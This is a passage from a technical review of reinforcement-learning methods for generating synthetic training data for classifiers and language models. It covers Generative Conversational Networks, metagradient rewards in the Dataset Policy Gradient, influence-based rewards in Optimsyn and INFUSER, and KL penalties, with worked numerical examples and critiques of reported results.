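where $U$ is the number of generator updates, $K$ the number of datasets per update, and $c$ the cost of one retraining, including writing the dataset and scoring the result. If the developers average over $r$ retrainings of each dataset, they multiply by $r$ as well.

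Suppose the travel classifier trains in 30 seconds on one graphics processor. With 200 updates and four datasets per update, the loop needs 800 retrainings, which take a little under seven hours. If the task model is a language model that needs an hour of fine-tuning, the same loop takes 800 hours. The retrainings within one update don't depend on each other, so running them on four machines would cut the wait to a quarter, but the total compute would stay the same.

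Tuning the loop's settings further multiplies the computation. *Knowledge-Grounded Conversational Data Augmentation with Generative Conversational Networks* rewarded its chatbots with a weighted sum of three text-similarity measures and chose the weights by grid search. If each of ten candidate settings needs a complete run, the search takes ten times as much computation as a single run.

Sundaram and colleagues capped their runs at 200 updates because of limited compute. If each update used four datasets and each dataset trained four task models, for example, 200 updates would require training 3,200 task models. Each is trained only briefly, but with reinforcement learning, so it has to write several answers to every problem it trains on.

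### How Generative Conversational Networks worked

The 2021 system *Generative Conversational Networks*, from Papangelis and colleagues at Amazon Alexa AI, ran this loop at a much smaller scale. It used PPO to adapt Generative Teaching Networks to text. The generator was DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2 with 82 million parameters. It was first trained on the seed data, and it wrote each example as a label followed by an utterance. In the experiments it received only a start marker, so its output also determined how many examples each intent got.

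In each round, Papangelis and colleagues trained a new classifier, based on the pretrained language model RoBERTa, for 100 iterations on batches of ten examples. They then scored it on the reward set and updated the generator with PPO. After 15 rounds, they used the generator to produce a final dataset and trained a final classifier on it for evaluation on the full test set.

The reward for a generated example $d$ had two parts:

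$$R_d=\alpha P_{\text{meta}}+(1-\alpha)P_d,\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

$P_{\text{meta}}$ is the classifier's score on the reward set and is the same for every example in a round. $P_d$ is the classifier's performance on the generated example, judged against the label that the generator wrote. If $P_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.70, a correct prediction ($P_d = 1$) gives the example a reward of 0.85, and a wrong one ($P_d = 0$) gives it 0.35.

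Apart from the KL term, all differences between examples in the same round therefore come from $P_d$. Fifteen rounds with one classifier each give only 15 values of $P_{\text{meta}}$, whereas the toy case needed 72 retrainings for one reliable direction. The reward set also shrank with the seed data: at the smallest setting it held 0.5% of the validation set, or at least one sentence per intent. Much of the learning probably came from $P_d$, which measures whether label and sentence agree according to the classifier, not whether the example improved the classifier. A generator can exploit such a term by writing easy examples. Papangelis and colleagues report no run with $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=0$, so the effects of the two parts can't be separated.

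The full reward subtracts a KL penalty:

$$R(d,a)=R_d-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid d)}{\rho(a\mid d)},$$

where $a$ is the generator's output, $\pi$ the generator and $\rho$ a DistilGPT2 reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ was set at 0.2 and adapted during training. The paper also describes copying the parameters of $\rho$ into $\pi$ after a number of epochs. Taken literally, that would undo the generator's training, so the authors probably meant the reverse.

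Real data dominated the early rounds and then faded out. For the first $I_{\text{warmup}}$ rounds, the number of iterations that included seed data was

$$i_w=\frac{I_{\text{warmup}}-i_{\text{meta}}}{I_{\text{warmup}}}\,I_{\text{learner}},$$

where $i_{\text{meta}}$ is the current round and $I_{\text{learner}}$ the number of iterations per classifier. The number of seed examples in each of those batches fell in the same proportion,

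$$n_{wb}=\frac{|b_{\text{gen}}|}{I_{\text{warmup}}}\,(I_{\text{warmup}}-i_{\text{meta}}),$$

with $|b_{\text{gen}}|$ the batch size. The overall share of seed data is the product of the two fractions, $(1-i_{\text{meta}}/I_{\text{warmup}})^2$. With a warm-up of ten rounds, say, round 5 would have 50 iterations with five seed examples each, a quarter of all the training data. The schedule protects the classifier from a poor early generator, but it also weakens the reward. If the rounds count from zero, the first classifier trains on seed data alone, and its $P_{\text{meta}}$ carries no information about the generated examples. Later scores can rise or fall because the seed data are disappearing, even if the generator stays the same.

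Papangelis and colleagues found that PPO was sensitive to its settings, mainly, they said, because each whole batch shared one reward. Adding $P_d$ seemed to speed up training. They also unfroze the generator's layers gradually and used plain stochastic gradient descent, which was much more stable than Adam, the usual optimiser.

### Accuracy with and without reinforcement learning

The hyphen in the paper's label "GCN-RL" is a minus sign. It marks the system without reinforcement learning, whose generator trained only on the seed data, while "GCN+RL" is the full system. The three intent datasets were ATIS (air travel), SNIPS (voice-assistant commands) and Facebook's Task-Oriented Dialogues, or TOD. Each percentage below is the share of the real data available, and all classifiers trained for 100 iterations.

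| Intent accuracy | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, seed data only | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.720 | 0.695 | 0.780 |
| ATIS, generator without RL | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.769 | 0.780 | 0.803 |
| ATIS, generator with RL | 0.732 | 0.734 | 0.809 | 0.816 | 0.851 |
| SNIPS, seed data only | 0.262 | 0.292 | 0.344 | 0.661 | 0.686 |
| SNIPS, generator without RL | 0.229 | 0.424 | 0.547 | 0.715 | 0.783 |
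| SNIPS, generator with RL | 0.602 | 0.638 | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.865 |
| TOD, seed data only | 0.700 | 0.706 | 0.710 | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| TOD, generator without RL | 0.780 | 0.855 | 0.840 | 0.904 | 0.899 |
| TOD, generator with RL | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.959 |

RL's gain stands out on SNIPS at 0.5%, where the generator without RL made the classifier slightly worse than seed data alone and RL raised accuracy from 0.229 to 0.602. On ATIS at 0.5% and 1%, RL added nothing, although the paper's text claims a win in every setting. Flight requests make up roughly three quarters of ATIS, so a score near 0.73 may mean little more than that the classifier usually predicts that intent. Across the table's 15 comparisons, the generator without RL added an average of 11.2 points to seed data alone, and RL added another 8.5, nearly three quarters of which came from SNIPS.

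Training the classifier for longer removes much of that advantage. With 1% of SNIPS, RL raised accuracy by 21.4 points when the classifier trained for 100 iterations, but by only 0.7 points, from 0.907 to 0.914, when it trained for 5,000. With 10% of the data, the gain fell from 8.2 points to 1.3 (0.926 to 0.939). On SNIPS, RL evidently improved mainly how fast a classifier could learn from the data, which is what a reward based on 100 iterations measures. One exception is a test on three SNIPS intents, also with 5,000 iterations, in which the system scored 0.822 without RL and 0.926 with it, compared with 0.881 for PROTODA, an earlier augmentation method.

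With all the real data and 5,000 iterations, the full system scored 0.956 on ATIS, 0.990 on TOD and 0.944 on SNIPS. Classifiers trained directly on the real data scored 0.929, 0.963 and 0.939. The paper has no results without RL for this setting, so the gains may come from the extra generated data alone.

Slot tagging, in which the task model marks the words that give a date, a city or another detail, proved harder:

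| Slot-tagging F1 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOD, seed data only | 0.541 | 0.567 | 0.617 | 0.723 | 0.741 |
| TOD, generator without RL | 0.558 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.860 |
| TOD, generator with RL | 0.597 | 0.728 | 0.815 | 0.838 | 0.868 |
| Restaurants8k, seed data only | 0.182 | 0.360 | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.774 |
| Restaurants8k, generator without RL | 0.313 | 0.481 | 0.633 | 0.622 | 0.771 |
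| Restaurants8k, generator with RL | 0.334 | 0.564 | 0.659 | 0.696 | 0.827 |
| SNIPS, seed data only | 0.347 | 0.454 | 0.618 | 0.705 | 0.770 |
| SNIPS, generator without RL | 0.342 | 0.494 | 0.654 | 0.782 | 0.819 |
| SNIPS, generator with RL | 0.326 | 0.483 | 0.719 | 0.804 | 0.899 |

RL added 4.0 points on average, about half its effect on intents, and on SNIPS it was slightly worse than no RL at the two smallest data sizes. Papangelis and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the data. The generator has to write the slots, their values and a sentence that contains those values exactly, and one small mismatch gives the whole example a low reward. The system became very fragile when it also had to write the word-by-word tags, so they made the tags by searching the sentence for the values. On the full data, F1 went from 0.969 to 0.968 on TOD, from 0.920 to 0.947 on Restaurants8k and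 from 0.938 to 0.943 on SNIPS.

All these numbers are averages of three runs without any measure of spread, so differences of a point or two mean little. The system was compared with few other methods. On SNIPS it beat C2C-GenDA, which reached 0.481 with 1% of the data, and lost to SC-GPT, which reached 0.981 with 10% but started from a larger model and 400,000 additional training pairs. It was not compared with the simplest alternatives, such as paraphrasing the seed sentences, which can be strong. The benchmark *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) cites work on emotion classification in which paraphrasing and translating into another language and back did at least as well as zero-shot generation.

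The paper also understates how much training its method requires. With 10% of the data, the intent classifiers reached 94.4% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on all the real data, "using 2% of the training iterations". (The figure for slot tagging was 91.8%.) The 2% compares the final classifier's 100 iterations with 5,000 and leaves out the 15 classifiers trained for the rewards. Including them brings the total to 1,600 iterations, or 32%, without counting the generator's own training.

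### Copied sentences in the generated data

Papangelis and colleagues checked for copying by counting the generated ATIS sentences that exactly matched one in the seed data or the full training set. They also computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in each generated sentence overlap with those in the others. A value near 1 means the sentences are nearly alike.

| Share of real data used as seed | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
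|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with the seed data, without RL | 1.57% | 0.37% | 0.37% | 3.27% | 7.83% | 66.33% |
| Matches with the seed data, with RL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.23% | 0.68% | 1.08% | 15.97% |
| Matches with the full training set, without RL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.63% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 14.33% |
| Matches with the full training set, with RL | 17.45% | 5.82% | 7.72% | 8.34% | 6.6% | 15.97% |
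| Self-BLEU, without RL | 0.977 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Self-BLEU, with RL | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.963 |

At 0.5%, more than a sixth of the RL-trained generator's sentences matched real training sentences outside the seed data. The authors take this as a sign that the generator learned to write valid new data.

Repetition is a more likely explanation. ATIS requests are short and formulaic, so a generator can produce a common one by chance, and if it then repeats that sentence, each copy counts as a match. The highest Self-BLEU with RL, 0.982, occurs at the same setting, which fits this explanation. The accuracy results fit it too. If a sixth of the dataset had been varied, correctly labelled real sentences, the classifier should have benefited, but RL did not improve accuracy on ATIS at 0.5%. DistilGPT2's original training data might also have included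 ATIS sentences, and RL might have made the model more likely to reproduce them. The rewards are very unlikely to have leaked whole sentences, because they passed only numbers to the generator.

The table may also contain an error. The seed data are part of the full training set, so any sentence that matches the seed data must also match the full set. If both rows describe the same sentences, the figures without RL contradict this at four of the five smaller sizes. At 100% the two sets are identical, yet the table gives 66.33% for one and 14.33% for the other. The figures with RL are consistent, but these problems in the same table make 17.45% a weak basis for any conclusion about novelty. RL reduced Self-BLEU at every size except 0.5%, but only from about 0.99 to 0.97, so the sentences remained very similar by this measure.

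### Retraining loops since 2021

The 2022 follow-up on chatbots dropped the fading schedule. Each new task model trained on the seed conversations plus the generated ones, and the final one used the generator from the round with the best validation score. When the seed was 1% of the conversations (86), human raters gave an average of 3.64 out of 5 to the chatbot trained on seed data alone, 3.64 with generated data but no RL, and 3.73 with RL. A chatbot trained on all the real conversations got 3.75.

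Knowledge F1, the word overlap between a reply and the facts it should use, rose slowly. It was 0.146 after both one and three rounds, 0.163 after five and 0.238 after ten. A rise was expected because Knowledge F1 was also part of the reward. BLEU-4, which compares replies with human ones, fell from 0.190 after five rounds to 0.085 after ten. The authors attribute this drop to more knowledgeable replies, but another table in the same paper lists a BLEU-4 of 0.083 after five rounds with the same stated settings. The drop may therefore reflect differences between runs or in unreported settings.

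Systems from 2025 and 2026 that retrain a text classifier for each reward are hard to find. The closest recent systems retrain language models, such as the self-editing model of Zweiger and colleagues and the mathematics system of Sundaram and colleagues. Sundaram and colleagues used problems that a model with three billion parameters had failed in all 128 attempts. Each generated dataset had 64 problems, and its reward was the retrained model's gain on 64 real ones. The generator never saw the real problems, so these gains were its only feedback. Sundaram and colleagues report that the generated problems raised the success rate on a single attempt fourfold on the MATH benchmark and twofold on HARP, from very low starting points.

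Work on generating data for text classifiers and similar task models now mostly uses rewards that don't require retraining the task model. *Balanced Training Data Augmentation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2025) uses a sentiment model to check whether a generated sentence keeps the original's sentiment, and trains the generator on pairs of better and worse outputs. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discriminator, as text GANs did, and adds a penalty for similarity to the source text. Neither reward measures whether the task model improves. *INFUSER* (2026) does aim to measure improvement, but it estimates the effect of each generated question from gradients, so each question gets its own reward.

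## Rewards for single examples from influence and metagradients

The most direct way to reward each generated sentence separately is to remove it, retrain the classifier and measure how far the score falls. In the travel example, that takes 201 training runs per round, one with all 200 sentences and 200 that each leave one out, and the noise between runs would be larger than most of the differences. Gradients can estimate the contributions of all 200 sentences from a single training run.

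### The value of an example in one training step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest way to train a neural network, moves the model's parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the average loss on a batch. Let $m$ be the task model's parameters, $\ell(m,x_i)$ its loss on example $x_i$, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Each of the $n$ examples has a weight $w_i$, normally 1. One step gives

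$$m'=m-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla\ell(m,x_i).$$

If the step is short, the score changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with this movement:

$$\Phi(m')\approx\Phi(m)-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla\Phi(m)\cdot\nabla\ell(m,x_i).$$

Each example's value is its term in the sum. If the score is minus the loss $L$ on the reward set, the two minus signs cancel, and the value is proportional to $\nabla L(m)\cdot\nabla\ell(m,x_i)$. An example is useful if the step that lowers its own loss also lowers the loss on the reward set.

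For example, a classifier with two parameters, $m_1$ and $m_2$, can separate cancellations from all other requests. It predicts that a sentence is a cancellation with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ starts at 0 and increases by $m_1$ if the sentence contains "cancel" and by $m_2$ if it contains "won't be needing". After training on the seed data, $m_1$ is 2 and $m_2$ is still 0, so a sentence with "cancel" gets a probability of 0.88, and one with "won't be needing" but not "cancel" gets 0.5.

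The loss gradient in this model is the predicted probability minus the correct value (1 for a cancellation, 0 otherwise), for each parameter that counts. Suppose the reward set contains one cancellation of each kind. Their gradients are $(-0.12,\,0)$ and $(0,\,-0.5)$, which average to $(-0.06,\,-0.25)$. Three generated examples then have these values:

| Generated sentence | Label | Training gradient | Dot product |
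|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to cancel my booking" | cancellation | (−0.12, 0) | 0.007 |
| "something came up, so we won't be needing the room" | cancellation | (0, −0.5) | 0.125 |
| the same sentence | other (wrong) | (0, 0.5) | −0.125 |

The example with unfamiliar phrasing has almost 18 times the value of the familiar one, and the example with the wrong label has a negative value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the approximation predicts that training on the second example alone will lower the reward-set loss by 0.0125, close to the exact decrease of 0.0123. With a learning rate of 10, it predicts a decrease of 1.25, which is more than the initial loss of 0.41.

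The values also go out of date as the classifier trains. An identical copy of the second sentence in the same batch would also get 0.125. But once the classifier gives such sentences a probability of 0.95, another copy would get a hundredth of that, because both gradients in the dot product have shrunk to a tenth of their earlier size.

### Influence functions

The dot product covers only the next step. Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate how a fully trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. *CUPID* (2025), which uses them to select demonstrations for training robots, gives the standard formula. For a reward-set loss, the estimated improvement is

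$$\nabla L(m)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(m,x),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If many training examples already hold a parameter in place, the loss rises steeply and the inverse Hessian shrinks the estimate. Suppose the curvature is 0.5 along $m_1$, because the seed data often contain "cancel", and 0.05 along $m_2$. The values of the two correctly labelled sentences become 0.014 and 2.5, so the rare phrasing gains even more.

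The derivation assumes that the parameters minimise the training loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around them. Developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches a minimum, and a large network has many directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Dividing by a curvature close to zero gives huge, unstable values. The curvature matrix is also too large to handle, with $10^{16}$ entries for a model with 100 million parameters, so practical methods often leave it out. TracIn (2020) saves the model at several points during training and adds up the gradient dot products from those points.

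### Differentiating through the whole training run

A metagradient follows the actual training run. The weight $w_i$ affects the parameters at the step where the model trains on $x_i$, those parameters affect the next step, and so on to the final score. The chain rule can trace this sequence backwards, but a direct implementation has to store every intermediate state. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that computes exact metagradients for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

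The same work found that exact derivatives of ordinary training runs do not necessarily help. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in a weight, so if the final score jumps as the weight varies, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. The remedy was to modify the training procedure until the score varied more smoothly.

Thrush and colleagues use metagradients as rewards in a method they call the Dataset Policy Gradient. In each update, the generator writes four versions of a text for every prompt. The task model trains on them from fixed starting parameters, with all example weights equal to 1, so the weights do not alter the training. Backpropagation from the final score then gives each example its reward,

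$$\tau_i=\left.\frac{\partial\,\Phi(\mathcal{A}(w,D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}.$$

GRPO compares the four versions from the same prompt and updates the generator. Grouping by prompt works here because the four rewards differ. Thrush and colleagues usually pooled all the texts into one training set, which was faster than training on four separate sets and barely changed the results.

### Why the derivative is the right reward

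Suppose a small change in the generator makes one sentence 1% more probable. On average, training on the new generator's output resembles training on the old output with a weight of 1.01 on that sentence. The change in the score is then about $0.01\,\tau_i$. More generally, samples from an old generator $p$ can stand in for samples from a new one, $\pi_\theta$, if each has the weight $\pi_\theta(x_i)/p(x_i)$. Let $F'$ be the expected score under this weighting. With the current generator as $p$, its gradient is

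$$\nabla_\theta F'=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_i)\Big],$$

which is REINFORCE with a separate reward for each example.

The developers want the gradient of $F$, the expected score when the task model trains on fresh, unweighted samples. Weighted and fresh samples produce the same average training gradient but scatter differently around it, so the two objectives are not identical. The theorem bounds the error for a task model that takes $T$ steps of SGD with batch size $B$:

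$$\sup_{\theta}\big\|\nabla F-\nabla F'\big\|=O\!\left(\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\eta T}\right).$$

Larger batches reduce the first term and smaller steps reduce both, while longer training increases the second. (In the proof, $T$ stands for the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$, which would make the second term smaller still.)

The proof assumes that the training loss is smooth and convex with bounded slope, and that gradient noise does not vanish in any direction. It also assumes that the score is bounded and does not change too abruptly with the parameters, and that the generator's log-probabilities and the expected score under weighted training vary smoothly with the generator's weights. Thrush and colleagues call these conditions fairly standard, but a neural network's loss is not convex. The theorem therefore gives a reason to think the reward is sensible, but its guarantee does not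 cover the models they used.

The bound also assumes plain SGD and a plain policy gradient, but the successful experiments used GRPO and trained the task model with Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. With SGD in the inner training run, the generator failed at almost every task, even though Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD and did not tune the Adam version. Adam was necessary even when the inner run had a single step. They conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam.

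One possible reason for the difference is the way Adam computes its first step. If Adam starts without a history, it moves a parameter with batch gradient $g$ by about $-\eta\,g/\sqrt{g^2+\varepsilon}$, and $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-9}$ in these experiments. For any gradient well above 0.00003, the step is already close to full length, so giving one example more weight hardly changes it. The derivative of $g/\sqrt{g^2+\varepsilon}$ is about 32,000 at $g=10^{-6}$ but only 1 at $g=10^{-3}$. The reward therefore depends mostly on parameters for which the examples' gradients nearly cancel out, and far less on those that every rephrased encyclopedia article moves in the same direction, which can dominate an SGD dot product. Thrush and colleagues did not test this explanation.

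### Patterns in GPT-2's weights

The generator in all the experiments was a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It received English Wikipedia articles with an instruction to rephrase them and wrote at most 128 tokens for each. The prompt did not mention the target, and training used no KL penalty.

The first target was a QR code in GPT-2's output weights, the matrix that converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Thrush and colleagues chose the 21×21 block in the upper left corner. After training, they coloured each of its 441 squares by whether the weight had risen or fallen. The direction of a change has no useful derivative, so they minimised a smooth loss instead:

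$$\mathrm{mean}\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-20\,Y\odot(P_c-P_i)}\big),$$

where $Y$ is the pattern written as 1 and −1, and $P_i$ and $P_c$ are the block before and after training. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry.

For each of the generator's 200 updates, it wrote 98,304 rephrased articles, and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps of 1,024 texts each. The final generator's texts produced a scannable QR code. QR codes can scan with some wrong squares, so some of the 441 may have been wrong. Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once because it took so much compute, and they did not validate it separately on unseen articles during training.

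They investigated the causes with a smaller pattern, the number 67 drawn in a block of 6×7 weights. The inner training run had 1, 8 or 96 steps, and the generator had 3,840, 480 or 40 updates respectively, so every version used about 3.9 million texts. They then judged each generator by training GPT-2 on its output for 96 steps. Only Adam with 96 inner steps got all 42 squares right, in a second run with a different sample of articles, after its first run came close. More inner steps generally gave more stable results, although the number of steps correlated only weakly with the score. The version with one step did worse despite having 96 times as many generator updates, so tracking an example's effects over more training steps apparently helped more than updating the generator more often. At the end of training, the generator still wrote recognisable Wikipedia rephrasings.

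The third target was a smaller norm (overall size) of the whole output matrix, and here the text became incoherent. In the published samples from the version with eight inner steps, an article about a rally driver turned into strings of unrelated words. Adam was again the only version to make reasonable progress, and with one inner step that progress stopped early. The total reduction in the norm was small in every case, since 96 training steps can change the weights only a little.

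### Languages and an identifier

It is hard to tell from a text whether it will shrink a matrix, so Thrush and colleagues also chose targets with a recognisable solution. They rewarded a lower loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian translations of LAMBADA, a collection of story passages. The easiest way to lower the loss should be to write in the same language. The dataset-level reward had failed in these experiments. Llama 3.2 now also served as the task model.

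With Adam metagradients, the generator switched to the right language in all four cases and kept its output varied. As well as SGD and the dataset-level reward, the researchers tried three surrogate rewards that compare text directly. One was the average similarity of a text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to those of the LAMBADA passages. Another was the probability that fastText, a language classifier, gave to the target language. The last was the edit distance to the passages, the number of single-character changes that would turn one text into the other. None of these reliably taught the language. To compare the data, the researchers trained the task model on 10 million tokens from each generator and measured its perplexity on held-out LAMBADA passages:

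| Training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Metagradient reward, Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Metagradient reward, SGD | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Dataset-level reward | 132.0 | 228.6 | 96.7 | 138.4 |
| Embedding similarity | 135.2 | 206.8 | 95.4 | 134.9 |
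| Edit distance | 130.9 | 212.8 | 94.1 | 137.5 |
| fastText | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| Real LAMBADA passages | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The SGD version did not produce German, but its texts still lowered German perplexity by a quarter and Spanish perplexity by almost three quarters. The Adam version's Spanish run may explain how. By update 59 its encyclopedia article had become a story with dialogue, still in English, and it changed to Spanish later. LAMBADA consists of stories, so learning the genre probably helps in any language. The SGD reward evidently carried some useful information, but too little to find the largest improvement.

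The fastText reward failed differently. In Spanish, the generator ended up repeating "el año en el año" endlessly. A language classifier labels this text as Spanish, but training on it raised perplexity from 204 to 368.

The data from the Adam version also helped a model that the generator had not been optimised for. The perplexity of Llama 3.2 Base, the version without instruction training, fell from 93.1 to 35.0 in German and from 163.0 to 20.2 in Spanish. Training directly on the real passages whose loss set the reward still gave lower perplexity in every case. The experiment shows how much information the reward can convey, but a developer who already has more than 2,000 suitable examples would have done better to train on them directly.

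The last target was a UUID, an identifier of 32 random-looking characters that did not appear in the prompts or the generator's initial output. The score was the task model's loss on that string, and the generator had 360 updates. The generator learned to write the complete identifier with Adam, but no part of it became more frequent with SGD or a dataset-level reward.

Partial matches make this possible, because training on any string of digits and hyphens slightly raises the probability that the task model assigns to the identifier. A per-example reward can pick out the one text in four that contains such a string. The samples progress from a summary of the article to a row of zeros with hyphens, and then to strings that share long stretches with the final answer.

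### Influence rewards with question-answering models

Other systems avoid differentiating through training and use the one-step estimate, which takes less compute. *Optimsyn* uses it to train the language model that writes the generator's instructions. This model, called the prompter, reads a document and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good question and answer about it. The generator, a much larger frozen model with 235 billion parameters, then writes one question-answer pair that should meet these criteria. If the pair passes basic format and safety checks, the reward is its estimated influence on the task model. Otherwise, the reward is −0.1. GRPO updates only the prompter, with five rubrics per document.

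The influence estimate is the cosine between the reward-set gradient and the step that Adam would take on the new pair. Adam's step depends on earlier gradients, so the task model first trains briefly on 10% of the initial synthetic data. *INFUSER* also uses a cosine, because a gradient's length varies with the length of the text and would distort a plain dot product. However, the cosine also discards useful information. In the two-parameter classifier, the familiar cancellation is worth so little partly because the classifier has already learned it and its gradient is short. The cosine ignores that length, so it is 0.23 for the familiar cancellation and 0.97 for the unfamiliar one, a ratio of about four instead of 18.

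An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 45.3% on six medical benchmarks before training and 53.4% after training on the *Optimsyn* data. Training on the best of five existing medical datasets gave 51.5%. In the humanities and social sciences, the average rose from 27.7% to 51.7%, compared with 49.5% for the best existing dataset. Fine-tuning of any kind produces much of the gain over a base model, so comparing rewards is more informative. With everything else unchanged, three rewards for general text quality gave medical averages of 47.8%, 48.5% and 50.1%.

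In medicine, the reward gradient came from the MedQA test questions, and MedQA was also one of the six benchmarks. Without MedQA, the influence reward still led the best quality reward by 2.7 points. The comparison includes no data from an untrained prompter, so it ranks the rewards but doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. In another comparison, with a smaller generator of 30 billion parameters, *Optimsyn* scored 50.2%. Montessori-Instruct, which uses influence to train the generator itself, scored 45.1% after one round and 48.3% after two.

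*Optimsyn* tested whether higher estimated influence means better training data by drawing random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 generated pairs, training a model on each subset and comparing the model's accuracy with the subset's influence. A fitted curve explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones. That is a strong relationship given retraining noise, but it concerns averages over thousands of pairs, and a reward for one pair is noisier. The test also covers only ordinary samples from one dataset, not what a generator might produce after long optimisation against the score.

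*INFUSER* gives further evidence that the optimiser matters. In its ablation runs with an eight-billion-parameter model, a generator trained on influence raised accuracy in mathematics and physics by 7.2 points, compared with 2.6 for a frozen generator. When plain SGD gradients replaced Adam's steps, results in mathematics and general reasoning fell to about the level of the frozen generator. But each of these figures comes from a single run, and the full system's mathematics and physics score had a standard deviation of 2.8 points over three runs. With a four-billion-parameter model, the trained generator beat the frozen one by only 0.4 points on average across all benchmarks.

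Normalisation mattered as well. To keep GRPO from magnifying noise in groups with nearly equal rewards, *INFUSER* adds the average standard deviation over all groups, $\sigma_{\mathcal{B}}$, to the denominator of the advantage:

$$A=\frac{s-\mu_d}{\sigma_d+\sigma_{\mathcal{B}}},$$

where $s$ is the influence of one question and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of its group. A group with a tenth of the usual spread then has advantages with a standard deviation of 0.09 instead of 1. With ordinary GRPO normalisation, the gain over a frozen generator largely disappeared.

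The reward is a poor measure of the generator's progress when the task model keeps its weights between rounds. In *INFUSER*, the average influence dropped within about 20 updates and then stayed close to zero. To find out whether the generator had stopped learning, the researchers froze the task model and the documents. The influence then rose from 0.00045 to 0.00082 over 20 updates. In normal training, the task model learns from the latest questions, which lowers the value of similar questions in the next round.

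### Classifier accuracy as the target

Most of the Dataset Policy Gradient's targets were patterns and norms in a weight matrix, or the loss on chosen text, which have little to do with classification. *Optimsyn* and *INFUSER* improved language models that answer questions. But the mechanism applies to any network that learns by gradient descent, including a classifier. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is about as large as the models developers often fine-tune as text classifiers, so differentiating through 96 training steps should be feasible for those models too.

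The developers need a smooth substitute for accuracy, such as cross-entropy. Accuracy changes only in steps, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere, and every generated sentence would get a reward of zero. The pattern experiments similarly minimised a logistic loss and counted correct squares afterwards. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Dataset Policy Gradient to scores from a language-model judge by replacing them with a difference in log-probabilities.

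Expected accuracy is another option. *INFUSER* and *CUPID* both treat the task model's answers or actions as random draws and estimate the gradient of the expected success rate with a policy gradient. A classifier with five intents does not need sampling, because if it drew its answer from its predicted probabilities, its expected accuracy would be the average probability it assigns to the correct intent, which is smooth.

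Expected accuracy and cross-entropy favour different training data. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, a reward sentence whose correct intent has a probability of 0.001 contributes a gradient a thousand times smaller under expected accuracy than under cross-entropy. This helps if the sentence is mislabelled, but if it is a real request of a kind the classifier has never learned, the generator gets almost no reward for examples that teach the classifier to recognise it.

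Unlike the language models in these experiments, a new classifier also starts with random values in its output layer. Its first gradients, and therefore a metagradient from a single step, would partly reflect those values. Training the classifier briefly on the seed data before computing any rewards would reduce this problem. *Optimsyn* warms up its task model in a similar way.

The size of the reward set may be the harder obstacle. *Optimsyn* repeated its medical experiment with fewer reward questions. With 800 or more, the average stayed at about 53%, but with 100 or 300 it was between 46% and 47%, barely above the untrained model's 45.3%. Choosing 100 questions to cover many different skills raised the average to 50.5%. In *INFUSER*, reward sets of 100 and 200 questions led to slightly worse results than leaving the generator frozen. The travel company has only 20 reward sentences, and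 even an exact metagradient would not remove the systematic error that comes from using so few.

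## Keeping generated text close to real data

A larger reward set would make the score more accurate, but it would not make the generator write like a traveller, because the reward depends only on the classifier. If "void void trip cancel" moves the classifier's parameters in a useful direction, it gets the same reward as a sentence a customer might send. The generator's output is readable because of pretraining, and reinforcement learning can make it less readable, as happened when Thrush and colleagues rewarded a smaller weight norm.

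### The optimum under a KL penalty

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Let $\rho$ be the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and suppose for now that every text $x$ has a fixed reward $R(x)$. The generator $\pi$ should maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\Big[R(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}\Big].$$

With $\beta=0$ the reference model drops out, and the best generator writes only the text with the highest reward, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out. For a positive $\beta$, the reward equals $\beta\log e^{R(x)/\beta}$, so the two terms combine into one logarithm:

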